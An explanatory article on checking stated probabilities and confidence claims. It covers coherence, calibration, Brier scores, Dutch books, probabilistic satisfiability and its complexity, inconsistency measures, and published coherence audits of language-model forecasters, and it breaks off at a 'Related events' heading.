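# Formal verification of stated probabilities and confidence claims

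## What a stated probability claims, and what checking it means

A stated probability is the number an agent gives for how likely a statement is to be true. Weather forecasters, doctors and AI language models all give such numbers. In computer science, formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets an exact specification. It cannot be applied directly to stated probabilities, because a claim such as "I am 90% sure" is not an exact specification until someone defines what would make it right or wrong.

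People disagree about what a stated probability means. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) recounts a survey in which Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant. Several people in New York and Berlin thought that three meteorologists in ten expected rain. A woman in Amsterdam thought the figure gave the amount of rain. Meteorologists mean that when the weather is like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten.

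### Four claims in one number

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant when the Thirty Years' War ended, and the assistant replies "1648, and I am 90% sure". A listener could take at least four claims from that reply.

One is that the number is consistent with the assistant's other numbers. If the assistant gives a 90% probability that the war ended in 1648, it cannot consistently give 80% that it ended before 1650, because a war that ended in 1648 also ended before 1650. Checking this requires more answers and the logic that connects them, but no knowledge of history. It also requires careful elicitation, which is how the questioner obtains the number, including the wording, the context, and whether questions are asked together or separately. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, reports a case from the documentation of a commercial decision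 model. The model gave 0.22 when a user asked for a single probability, and 0.01 for "yes" when the user posed the same question as a choice between yes and no.

The listener may instead take "90% sure" to mean that nine in ten of all the answers the assistant marks this way are right. This is close to the meteorologists' reading, and checking it requires a collection of such answers and knowledge of whether each is right.

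A listener may also expect an assistant that says "90%" to act as if it were 90% sure. This reading has a long tradition. On the standard view of personal probability, as Dawid describes it, your 40% for rain describes the odds at which you would bet on rain. An assistant seldom bets, but it does choose between answering and declining. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *c* points, and declining earns nothing, then answering at 90% has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1*c*, which is positive whenever *c* is below 9. An assistant that says "90%" and still declines when *c* is 2 is acting as if its probability of being right were below two thirds. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) had four models rate their confidence in their answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and used the ratings to predict when the models would abstain.

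The last claim concerns where the number came from. An engineer could run the model twenty times on the same question, get "1648" in eighteen of the runs, and report 18/20. Anyone with access to the model can repeat that computation. When the model itself writes "90%" in a sentence, the number's origin is less certain. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that such an answer is just more text, and that a model learns how people express confidence rather than how often they are right when they do. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives this view some support. It reports that instruction-following models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, mostly give near-maximum confidence whether or not they are correct. But it also cites evidence that models compute a confidence signal while generating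 the answer, store it, and retrieve it when asked. So the written number may well come from a computation, but finding out which one requires access to the model's internals.

Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) studied how language models interpret probability words and found that the models' consistency with themselves was only loosely related to how well calibrated they were. An engineer's 18/20 can come from a transparent procedure and still be far too high if the model makes the same mistake on every run.

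### Why one outcome settles so little

If the assistant says it is 90% sure and turns out to be wrong, the error does not refute the claim, which allowed a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. A correct answer would not have refuted a claim of 60% or 99% either. Three days after announcing that American troops had killed Osama bin Laden, Barack Obama said that the intelligence on bin Laden's whereabouts had been "a 55/45 situation". Dawid asks whether the outcome justified that assessment in any sense. It is hard to see how it could have, since a probability of 55% makes bin Laden's presence slightly more likely than not, and a probability of 80% makes it more likely still.

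In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) argues that an event has no true probability against which to check a stated one, because every probability depends on the method that produced it. His example, taken from Dawid, is Angelina Jolie, whose doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure presumably came from statistics on women with a particular gene mutation. Doctors who sorted patients into different categories could have arrived at another number without making a mistake. Even if true probabilities do exist, nobody can observe them directly to check a stated number.

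Extreme claims are a partial exception. A single failure refutes a claim of 100%, and a disaster casts serious doubt on a claim that its chance was one in a million. The underlying rule, which statisticians call Cournot's principle, is that an event of very small probability will not happen, so if it does, it discredits the theory that made it improbable. But as Shafer points out in *ERCIM News*, improbable events happen all the time. Whichever ticket wins a lottery, for example, was unlikely to win. The principle works only if the checker picks the event beforehand. In Shafer's own version, the checker places imaginary bets against the forecaster before seeing the outcomes.

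A single case of harm in a thousand uses would be strong evidence against a claim that the chance of harm is one in a million per use, but a thousand uses without harm would be almost no evidence for it. Even if the true chance were one in a thousand, a thousand independent uses would all pass without harm about 37% of the time.

To learn more, a checker needs evidence beyond a single forecast and its outcome. The checker can ask for probabilities of logically related statements, collect a long series of outcomes, observe what the agent chooses when the choice has consequences, or examine how the system computes the probability.

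### Atoms, joint probability and coherence

Take two events, rain tomorrow and a late train. Together they can turn out in four ways, and each complete way for all the events in question to turn out is an atom. A joint distribution assigns a probability to every atom so that the probabilities sum to 1:

| Atom | Probability |
|---|---|
| Rain, train late | 0.2 |
| Rain, train on time | 0.1 |
| No rain, train late | 0.1 |
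| No rain, train on time | 0.6 |

Every other probability about these events follows by addition. Rain has probability 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and so does a late train. The probability of both is 0.2, and the probability of at least one is 0.4.

A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another occurs. If the probability of rain is 0.3 and the probability of both rain and a late train is 0.2, then the probability of a late train given rain is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. Höltgen justifies the division with an example of 100 days on which events match these probabilities. It rains on 30 of the days, and the train is late on 20 of those 30. A forecaster who gives the same probability every rainy day, and no forecast on other days, must say 20/30 for the forecasts to add up to the 20 late trains.

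Stated probabilities are coherent if at least one joint distribution agrees with all of them. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.3 for rain, 0.3 for a late train and 0.4 for both. No distribution fits, because rain and a late train together cannot be more probable than rain alone. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) give a real example in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, which they chose because it was unusually bad. They asked a language model about a stock's next-day return, measured in units of the stock's recent standard deviation. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. Such incoherence exposes an agent to a Dutch book, a set of bets at its own stated probabilities on which it loses money whatever happens.

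Many different sets of probabilities are coherent. An agent that assigns 0.3 to rain and 0.3 to a late train can coherently assign anything from 0 to 0.3 to both happening. Andrews and Sarkar observe that a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. They add that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not correspond to anything one could call its beliefs.

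### Calibration and the Brier score

An agent is calibrated if a share *p* of the claims it states at probability *p* turn out true. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gives the example of a forecaster whose 30 percent events occur 30 percent of the time in the long run. Höltgen uses a more general condition, under which predictions are calibrated on a chosen set of events if they sum to the number of those events that occur. Whether predictions meet this condition can depend on the set. Suppose an agent gives 0.9 to fifty statements and 0.1 to fifty others, and half of each group are true. The predictions sum to 50 and 50 statements are true, so the agent is calibrated over the whole hundred. But the ordinary definition groups statements by stated probability, and on that grouping the agent's probabilities are 0.4 too high for the first fifty and 0.4 too low for the rest.

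Neither condition rewards an agent for telling true statements from false ones. Forecasters use scores to do that. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed one in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), which blamed more than half a century of controversy over verifying weather forecasts on the difficulty of agreeing on a scale of goodness. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower is better. A claim at 0.9 scores 0.01 if true and 0.81 if false. If ninety of a hundred such claims are true, their average score is 0.09.

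Four imaginary forecasters show that some of these properties can hold without the others. They work in a town where it rains on exactly half the days. Every evening, each of them answers separately whether it will rain tomorrow and whether it will stay dry.

| Forecaster | "Rain?" | "Dry?" | Coherent | Calibrated | Brier score, both questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 before wet days, 0 before dry days | always 0.5 | no | yes | 0.125 |
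| Bob | always 0.9 | always 0.1 | yes | no | 0.41 |
| Cal | always 0.5 | always 0.5 | yes | yes | 0.25 |
| Dee | 1 before wet days, 0 before dry days | the reverse | yes | yes | 0 |

Ann is adapted from Kato's example. Her two answers sum to 1.5 or 0.5, never to 1, yet her answers to each question are perfectly calibrated when taken separately. She is always right when she is certain, and half the days on which she says "0.5 for dry" are dry. Bob is coherent but wrong about the climate. Cal, who always says 50%, and Dee, who owns a crystal ball, come from Dawid. Both are coherent and calibrated, but Cal's forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Ann fails the coherence check every day but has a better score than Cal, who passes both checks.

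The two properties are linked, but more weakly than people tend to assume. Kato proves that if an agent is calibrated on each question separately, its average answers must be coherent, and Ann's averages are 0.5 and 0.5. But she is calibrated only when the days are grouped by one answer at a time. Grouping them by both answers shows that it is never dry when she says "1 for rain, 0.5 for dry". In the other direction, Dawid proves that a coherent Bayesian, someone who holds a single joint distribution and updates it as outcomes arrive, *expects* to be well calibrated. Bob, who expects rain on nine days in ten, can satisfy that theorem and still be poorly calibrated when it rains on only five.

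### Proofs, tests and the cost of checking

Checks of these properties give different guarantees. A checker who shows that no joint distribution fits 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 has a proof, which no further data can overturn. But the proof's premises can be wrong. Kato warns that a checker who encodes the logical relation between two questions incorrectly will refute the wrong claim.

A checker can judge long-run calibration only from a finite sample, so it has to use a statistical test, which is a rule with a known error rate for rejecting claims. Suppose the rule is to reject "90% sure" if 84 or fewer out of 100 independent claims are true. An assistant that is right 90% of the time will fail about 4% of the time by chance, while one that is right only 85% of the time will pass more often than not. A larger sample reduces both errors but cannot eliminate them. Small risks require very large samples.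 Ruling out a chance of harm above one in a million, at a 5% error rate, takes about three million independent uses without a single harm.

Proofs have a cost too, in computation, and computer scientists sort problems by it. The central notion is the certificate, a piece of evidence that lets a checker confirm an answer quickly without finding it from scratch. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Ask whether thirty events can turn out in a way that satisfies a long list of conditions. Finding such an atom may mean searching through 2³⁰ of them, a little over a billion, but once somebody names one, the checker only has to read down the list. (Kato uses the word differently, for a lower bound on how badly calibrated a predictor is.)

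NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates, and it includes the question about thirty events. Problems in co-NP have short certificates for "no". An example is whether a statement is true in every atom, since a single atom where it fails proves that the answer is "no". PSPACE contains both classes. Its problems need only a moderate amount of memory but perhaps exponential time, and a typical one is whether the first player in a game with a fixed number of moves can force a win against every possible reply. Most researchers believe that the hardest problems in these classes have no fast general solution, although nobody has proved it. The classes describe worst cases, and many individual questions within them are easy. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case, however much time and memory the algorithm has. The classic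 example, due to Alan Turing, is whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop.

Probability claims become harder to check as the language for making them becomes richer. Probabilities for ten logically unrelated statements cannot contradict one another, so checking their consistency takes no computation. Once an agent can join statements with "and", "or" and "not", its claims can overlap, and each added event can double the number of atoms, the possible combinations of events occurring or not occurring. If the agent can also say that two events are independent, the checker has to reason about products of unknown probabilities. If it can make claims about what arbitrary programs will eventually do, some of the questions become undecidable. Checking also becomes harder as the number of claims grows. Scientist AI, a proposed system that would answer questions with probabilities instead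 of pursuing goals, could answer far more questions than any checker could list.

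## Checking a finite list of probabilities for contradictions

A computer can decide whether a finite list of stated probabilities is coherent using only the numbers and the logical relations between the statements. Computer scientists call this problem probabilistic satisfiability, or PSAT. George Boole posed a version of it in 1854, and several people rediscovered it before Nils Nilsson introduced it to artificial intelligence researchers in 1986, as Finger recounts in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019).

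### The procedure

Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.6 for rain tomorrow (A), 0.5 for a late train (B) and 0.05 for both. A checker can proceed as follows:

1. List the events and write down how they are logically related. Here, one of the events is the conjunction "A and B".
2. Enumerate the atoms, leaving out any that logic rules out. Two unrelated statements give four atoms.
3. Build a table with a row for each event and a column for each atom. Write 1 where the event occurs in that atom and 0 where it does not. This table is the incidence matrix, *M*.
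4. Ask whether any probabilities for the atoms reproduce the stated numbers. If *p* is the list of stated numbers and *π* the list of unknown atom probabilities, the question is whether *Mπ* = *p* has a solution in which no entry of *π* is negative and the entries sum to 1.

| Event | Both | A only | B only | Neither | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
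| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Step 4 is a linear program, a problem in which every condition on the unknowns is a linear equation or inequality. Standard software solves such problems, but this one is small enough to do by hand. The bottom row gives "both" a probability of 0.05, so "A only" must have 0.55 and "B only" 0.45. Those three sum to 1.05, which leaves −0.05 for "neither", so no distribution fits. If the agent had given *x* for the conjunction, "neither" would have received *x* − 0.1, so coherence requires *x* to be at least 0.1.

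The same program can handle vaguer claims, because "at least 75%" is an inequality. In one of Finger's examples, three observers describe an infestation of ants. One says that at least 75% of the ants had mandibles or could carry pieces of leaf. Another says that at most a third had mandibles or could *not* carry leaves, and the last says that at most 15% had mandibles. It's hard to tell by eye, but all three can be right, for instance if 70% of the ants carry leaves without having mandibles, 20% do neither, 5% have mandibles only and 5% do both. The program can also handle conditional probabilities, since "0.7 for a late train given rain" means that the probability of both is 0.7 times the probability of rain, which is a linear equation. It can't handle claims of independence, because they multiply one unknown by another.

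Software can do step 4, but somebody has to get step 1 right. If a checker treats two questions as being about the same event, their rows in *M* are identical and any difference between the answers is a contradiction. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) applies this rule only to wordings that the person deploying the model has declared to mean the same thing. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) suggests giving a language model one fixed role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it is unclear whether its answers in different roles should agree.

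### De Finetti's theorem

Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a finite list of stated probabilities is coherent if and only if there is no Dutch book against it. So when the search for a distribution fails, there must be a set of bets that wins on every atom.

A coherent agent is safe from a guaranteed loss. If some distribution agrees with all the stated probabilities, then every bet at those probabilities, and every combination of such bets, has an expected profit of zero under that distribution. A combination that won on every atom would have a positive expected profit, so no such combination exists.

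An incoherent agent is never safe, and we can see this by treating each column of *M* as a point in space. In the example, the points are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). A coherent list is a weighted average of these points, with the atom probabilities as weights, so the coherent lists fill a solid with these four points as its corners. The agent's list, (0.6, 0.5, 0.05), lies outside it. A plane can always separate a solid of this kind from a point outside it. Here the plane comes from the expression "A plus B minus the conjunction", which equals 1 at the first three corners and 0 at the fourth, but 1.05 at the agent's list.

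That expression also describes the bets. A bettor sells the agent a ticket on A and a ticket on B, each paying 1 if its event occurs, and buys from the agent a ticket on the conjunction. At the agent's prices, the bettor takes in 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.05 = 1.05 and never has to pay out more than 1. This is an example of duality, which means that either the original linear program has a solution or a second program built from the same numbers has one, and the solution to the second is a Dutch book.

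### How large is the contradiction?

A bettor who can win a penny for certain can win a million by raising the stakes. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore uses Dutch books only to establish whether a contradiction exists. To measure its size, a checker has to limit the stakes. The arbitrage profit is the largest guaranteed profit when the stakes, ignoring their signs, add up to at most one unit:

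max over *b* with Σᵢ|*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1 of [ min over atoms *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ) ]

Here *b*ᵢ is the stake on event *i*, and a negative stake means selling. The inner minimum finds the atom that is worst for the bettor, and the outer maximum finds the bets that do best on their worst atom. In the example the best bets sell A and B and buy the conjunction, one third of a unit each:

| Atom | Sell A at 0.6 | Sell B at 0.5 | Buy "A and B" at 0.05 | Total |
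|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −0.1333 | −0.1667 | +0.3167 | +0.0167 |
| A only | −0.1333 | +0.1667 | −0.0167 | +0.0167 |
| B only | +0.2000 | −0.1667 | −0.0167 | +0.0167 |
| Neither | +0.2000 | +0.1667 | −0.0167 | +0.3500 |

The guaranteed profit is about 0.0167. For the three stock forecasts that Andrews and Sarkar picked out as unusually bad, it is about 0.0111.

The same number has a meaning that doesn't involve betting. It is the largest single adjustment needed to reach a coherent list, when the adjustments are chosen to keep that largest one as small as possible:

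min over distributions *π* of [ max over events *i* of |(*Mπ*)ᵢ − *p*ᵢ| ]

Andrews and Sarkar derive this from the profit formula in three steps. First, the bettor's profit in the worst atom equals the lowest average profit under any distribution over atoms, because an average can't be lower than its lowest part. Second, the standard minimax theorem allows the maximum and the minimum to be swapped, so that the distribution is chosen before the bets. Third, once the distribution is fixed, the bettor profits most by putting the whole unit on the event where the distribution and the stated number differ most. In the example, lowering A and B by 0.0167 and raising the conjunction by 0.0167 gives 0.583, 0.483 and 0.067, which is coherent. If every adjustment had to be smaller than 0.0167, the numbers could not be made coherent.

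The profit depends on which events the checker asks about. Adding events to a list can raise the profit but never lower it, so it is unfair to compare the profit on a list of fourteen claims with the profit on a different list of a hundred.

Most agents that state probabilities, including AI assistants, will never sell bets on them, and philosophers disagree about what a Dutch book shows about such agents. Frank Ramsey mentioned the danger only in passing, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, people have argued ever since about what he meant to show and whether a sound version of the argument exists. Coherence also improves accuracy, which matters even without bets. Dragonevskiy, extending earlier work by Predd and colleagues, proves that moving an incoherent list to the nearest coherent one improves its Brier score *on every atom*, where "nearest"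 means the smallest sum of squared adjustments. In the rain and train example, the nearest list is again 0.583, 0.483 and 0.067. Moving to it requires no new information about trains or the weather, and improves the score by about 0.011 if neither event happens and by a little under 0.0003 otherwise.

### Allowing for rounding

An agent that rounds its answers can look incoherent when it isn't. Three equally likely outcomes, exactly one of which must occur, might receive 0.33 each, which adds up to 0.99. If the unrounded numbers were coherent and rounding moved each by at most *r*, then the stated list is within *r* of a coherent one, so by the adjustment form of the arbitrage profit, the profit is at most *r*. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, so rounding could account for a profit of at most 0.00005. For whole percentages the limit is 0.005, and the three answers of 0.33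 give a profit of 0.0033, which is within it.

Many people and language models round more coarsely than that. If the agent in the example rounds to the nearest 5%, its numbers can be off by 0.025, which is more than the profit of 0.0167. It could have started from the coherent list 0.583, 0.483 and 0.067 and rounded to the numbers it stated. The Dutch book still proves that the stated numbers contradict one another, but it is no longer evidence that the agent's unrounded probabilities do. A careful checker will therefore find out how an agent rounds, or replace each number with the range it could have come from. These ranges are free of contradiction if at least one probability distribution falls inside all of them.

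Software that solves linear programs rounds its calculations, so it may report a tiny profit for a coherent list. To be certain, the checker can write the proposed stakes as exact fractions and recompute the payoffs.

### Why checking pairs is not enough

Checking claims two events at a time, instead of using the full table, can miss a contradiction. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.5 to each of three events, A, B and C, and 0.05 to each pair occurring together. Any two of the events pass the check. For A and B, for example, the agent can assign 0.05 to both, 0.45 to each one alone and 0.05 to neither. But the three events together fail, because the probability that at least one occurs would have to be at least 1.5 − 0.15 = 1.35, which is greater than 1.

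The probabilities for all three events together are contradictory. The probability that at least one event occurs is the sum of the single probabilities, minus the sum of the pair probabilities, plus the probability of all three. The last term cannot be negative, so the total is at least 1.5 − 0.15 = 1.35, which exceeds the maximum of 1. A bettor who sells the three single events and buys the three pairs, one sixth of a unit each, is guaranteed a profit of at least 0.35/6, or about 0.058. The contradiction is more than three times as large as the one in the rain and train example, even though every pair passes its own check. Rounding to the nearest 5% can't explain it.

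Finger gives a more realistic example. A doctor believes that a disease appears only in people with at least two of three genes, and finds each gene in 60% of patients. Any two of these 60% figures are compatible with the theory, but all three together are not, because the average patient would have 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 of the genes and the theory requires at least two.

Checking groups of claims finds only contradictions that fit within a single group, so each increase in group size can reveal more. Dragonevskiy considers bettors who may bet on at most *k* claims at once, and shows that for a fixed *k* the time needed to rule out a profit for all of them grows only as a power of the number of claims. The list about A, B and C contains six claims, three about single events and three about pairs. Dropping any one of them leaves five that are coherent, so checking every group of five would miss the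 contradiction.

Pairwise checks are enough when the pairs don't form a loop. Suppose the agent gives probabilities for A, B, C, "A and B" and "B and C", but not for "A and C". If each pair passes, a checker can always construct a joint distribution by starting with A, adding B according to its probability given A, and then adding C according to its probability given B. This works because no claim connects C back to A. In the example that fails, the agent also gives a probability for "A and C", which closes the loop.

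### The cost of checking

Andrews notes that the time needed to solve a linear program grows only polynomially in the number of atoms and events. But the number of atoms can grow exponentially with the number of basic statements. Ten basic statements can have 1,024 atoms, and a hundred can have about 10³⁰, far too many to write down as columns.

A coherent list nevertheless has a short certificate. *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) uses a standard fact about linear programs: if a system of equations has a solution without negative entries, it has one with no more nonzero entries than equations. A list of *n* claims gives *n* equations, and the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 gives one more. So if any distribution fits the list, then so does one with at most *n* + 1 atoms. For fifty claims about a hundred basic statements, the certificate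 can be 51 atoms with their probabilities. For each claim, the checker adds up the probabilities of the atoms in which the claim holds and compares the total with the stated number, so PSAT is in NP.

Finding those atoms can be very hard. If every stated probability is 1, the question becomes whether some atom makes all the statements true, which is the classic NP-complete problem. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything else in NP. Georgakopoulos and colleagues prove that PSAT stays NP-complete even when no claim joins more than two basic statements, a case that is easy without probabilities.

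Their proof turns a colouring puzzle into a list of probabilities. The puzzle is to colour the dots of a network red, green or blue so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. An agent assigns a probability of one third to each colour for each dot, and is certain that no dot has two colours and that no two joined dots share a colour. If the puzzle has a solution, rotating the colours produces two more, and giving each of the three solutions a probability of one third fits every claim. Conversely, if some distribution fits the claims, the three colours of a dot exclude one another and their probabilities sum to 1, so in any atom with positive probability every dot has exactly one colour, and that atom solves the puzzle. The probabilities of one third are needed because an atom in which no dot has any colour would satisfy all the other claims.

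Incoherence is harder to certify. A Dutch book against *n* claims is a list of *n* stakes, but the checker has to verify that it wins on every atom, and there may be 10³⁰ atoms. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that looking for an atom on which it loses amounts to solving MAXSAT, in which each statement has a weight and the task is to find the atom whose true statements have the greatest total weight. The yes-or-no form of MAXSAT is also NP-complete. A single losing atom is enough to show that a proposed Dutch book is flawed, but nobody knows a short way to prove in general that one is sound. A method that supplied a quickly checkable proof for every incoherent list would show that NP and co-NP are the same class, which most researchers doubt.

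Many actual contradictions are much easier to confirm because they involve only a few basic statements. Confirming the Dutch book against the claims about A, B and C requires checking only eight atoms, even if the list contains a thousand other claims.

For larger problems, Finger describes column generation, which avoids writing out the whole of *M*. In terms of bets, it works roughly as follows. The program starts with a handful of atoms and searches for bets that win on all of them. It then uses a SAT solver, software that searches for an atom meeting given conditions, to look for an atom on which those bets do not win. If the solver finds one, the program adds it to the collection and searches for new bets. If there is no such atom, the bets are a Dutch book. If at some point no bets win on all the atoms collected so far, then by de Finetti's theorem a distribution over those few atoms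 reproduces the stated numbers. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, report that column generation can handle large problems, though it still takes exponential time in the worst case.

Some kinds of list can be checked with fast methods that always work. Georgakopoulos and colleagues give one for lists where each claim involves at most two basic statements and the connections between the statements contain no loops.

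### Other measures of inconsistency

Arbitrage profit depends only on the largest adjustment. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (Thimm, 2009) instead uses the smallest possible *sum* of adjustments. In the rain and train example, this sum is 0.05, which the agent can achieve by raising the conjunction's probability to 0.10 and changing nothing else. The sum is also the guaranteed profit of a bettor who may stake up to one unit on each event, instead of one unit in total.

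Choosing between arbitrage profit and the sum of adjustments can change which agent looks worse. Suppose a second agent gives probabilities of 0.50 and 0.54 to two wordings of the same event. Its arbitrage profit is higher than in the rain and train example (0.02 against 0.0167), but its sum of adjustments is lower (0.04 against 0.05). Both rankings are valid, because the sum grows as small contradictions add up across a long list, while the arbitrage profit stays at the level of the worst one.

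Thimm also measures how much each claim contributes to the inconsistency, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. It averages how much each claim increases the inconsistency when it is added to the list, over every possible order of adding the claims. In the rain and train example, any two of the claims are coherent and the contradiction appears only when the third is added, so each claim is assigned a third of the inconsistency. That split is fair, but a checker needs evidence from outside the list to know which number to correct.

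De Bona and Finger prove that no measure of a list's incoherence can have all three of these properties: it is zero exactly when the list is coherent, it changes only slightly when the numbers change slightly, and it ignores any claim that plays no part in a contradiction. Thimm presented his measure as having all three. In the proof, a claim plays no part in a contradiction if it belongs to no minimal contradictory group, meaning a contradictory group that becomes coherent when any one member is removed.

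In De Bona and Finger's proof, an agent gives 0.51 to "A and B", 0.5 to "A and not B", and 0.8 to A. The first two numbers contradict each other because they sum to more than 1, and 0.8 is compatible with either one alone. The claim about A therefore belongs to no minimal contradictory group, and the measure should ignore it. As 0.51 shrinks towards 0.5, the contradiction between the two conjunctions disappears, so a measure that ignores the claim about A must approach zero. But at 0.5 the conjunctions imply that A is certain, which contradicts 0.8, so the measure can't be zero. Arbitrage profit avoids this problem because it takes the claim about A into account. At 0.51 it is 0.005 for the two conjunctions alone and 0.07 with the claim about A included. In the journal version of their work, *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, De Bona and Finger (2015) conclude that minimal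 contradictory groups are the wrong tool for analysing probabilistic inconsistency. A checker who repaired every such group could still be left with an incoherent list.

These measures treat all claims alike, although a checker may have good reason to trust some more than others. If the 0.6 for rain came from a long weather record and the other two numbers were guesses, it would make sense to keep the 0.6 and change each of the others by 0.025. De Bona and Finger describe a general linear program that allows for these differences in confidence.

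Probabilistic dependency graphs also use weights, but they are designed to represent contradictions as well as measure them. Each arrow in such a graph carries a table of conditional probabilities and a weight for how much to trust it, and the tables don't have to agree. In its basic form, the degree of inconsistency is the smallest weighted disagreement any single joint distribution can have with the tables. Disagreement is relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. *Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2020) shows why keeping a contradiction can be useful with the example of someone who has conflicting beliefs about whether guns are legal. If the conflict comes from confusing two definitions of "gun", averaging the numbers removes the evidence of the confusion, so it would be better to notice the conflict and look up the law.

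Checking takes more computation because of this flexibility. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) proves that even approximating the degree of inconsistency to a requested precision is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the atoms that satisfy a list of conditions. *A Unified Theory of Probabilistic Modeling, Dependence, and Inconsistency* (Richardson, 2024) shows that calculating the degree of inconsistency is closely equivalent to inference, which is working out what the graph implies about other probabilities. Because the full calculation is so hard, *Local Inconsistency Resolution* (Richardson, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) proposes an algorithm that repeatedly selects one part of the graph and reduces the contradictions there.

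## What coherence audits of language models have found

Since 2023, several research groups have asked language models for probabilities and checked whether the answers contradict one another. They found contradictions in nearly every model they tested, but the worst models were about a hundred times as incoherent as the best.

### How an audit works

An auditor chooses events with clear logical relations, writes a question about each one, and asks the model each question in a separate session. The auditor then extracts a number from each reply and computes how far the numbers are from coherence.

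Asking related questions in separate sessions stops the model from adjusting its answers to match one another. It also resembles ordinary use, where different people ask the questions and nobody compares the replies.

Extracting the numbers is surprisingly hard. Andrews and Sarkar told models to return a single number and repeated the query whenever a reply had the wrong form. Dragonevskiy instead read off the probabilities that models assigned to possible answers such as "yes" and "no". In the first run, one of the lettered options began with the same token (the unit of text a model processes) as the Russian word for "true". This reversed answers, so Dragonevskiy discarded the run.

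### The first audits

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed coherence audits for models whose answers people cannot check directly. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must also give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, even though nobody can verify the 50% figure itself.

One audit tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on four rules. The probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to 1, and two wordings of the same question must get the same answer. Forecasts of a sporting record must not get worse for later dates. Conditional probabilities must satisfy Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A). GPT-4 violated the negation rule by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of cases and Bayes' rule by more than 0.2 in 58.8%. These rates are not directly comparable because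 each rule had its own scale. On the scale for Bayes' rule, a difference of only 0.04 between the two sides of the equation counts as 0.2.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) extended the list to ten rules and measured violations of each by the profit a bettor could guarantee. The bettor trades with a market maker whose prices move with each trade, so these profits are not on the same scale as the arbitrage profit defined earlier.

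Less coherent models also tended to forecast worse. Across about a dozen forecasters, the correlation between incoherence and Brier score (where higher is worse) was 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions generated from news articles. The correlation varied widely by rule. For the rule that P(A) × P(B given A) must equal P(A and B), it was 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For negation, it was 0.60 and −0.36, so models that violated the negation rule more tended to forecast slightly better on the news questions.

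Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the overall correlation arises because better models are better at both tasks. Still, incoherence correlated somewhat more strongly with the Brier scores (0.55) than the models' error rates on a university-level exam did (0.38).

### Fifteen models forecast stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar put 365,100 questions about stock returns to fifteen models. Most went to GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI that anyone can download.

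The audit sampled 100 stock-days, each a stock paired with a trading day between August and December 2025. The model saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, but not the company's name. The next day's return could fall in one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or 1 and above. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones, and the model gave a probability for each in a separate session.

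Mean arbitrage profit was lowest for GPT-OSS-120B among the fifteen models, at about 0.002 per unit staked. At least one of its 14 answers would typically have to change by about 0.2 percentage points to remove the arbitrage. Rounding could explain only about a fortieth of this profit. The profit was at least 0.01 on 6 of the 100 stock-days. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest mean profit, 0.199, which corresponds to a change of about 20 percentage points.

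The Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. Next-day returns are hard to predict, so even an excellent forecaster could not do much better. The rankings by coherence and by Brier score largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but the audit separated the models more clearly. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in coherence and 32 in Brier score. Andrews and Sarkar warn that some newer models may have been trained on the outcomes. A model that had memorised them would have a perfect Brier score and an arbitrage profit of zero, so memorisation could inflate the correlation.

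#### Related events

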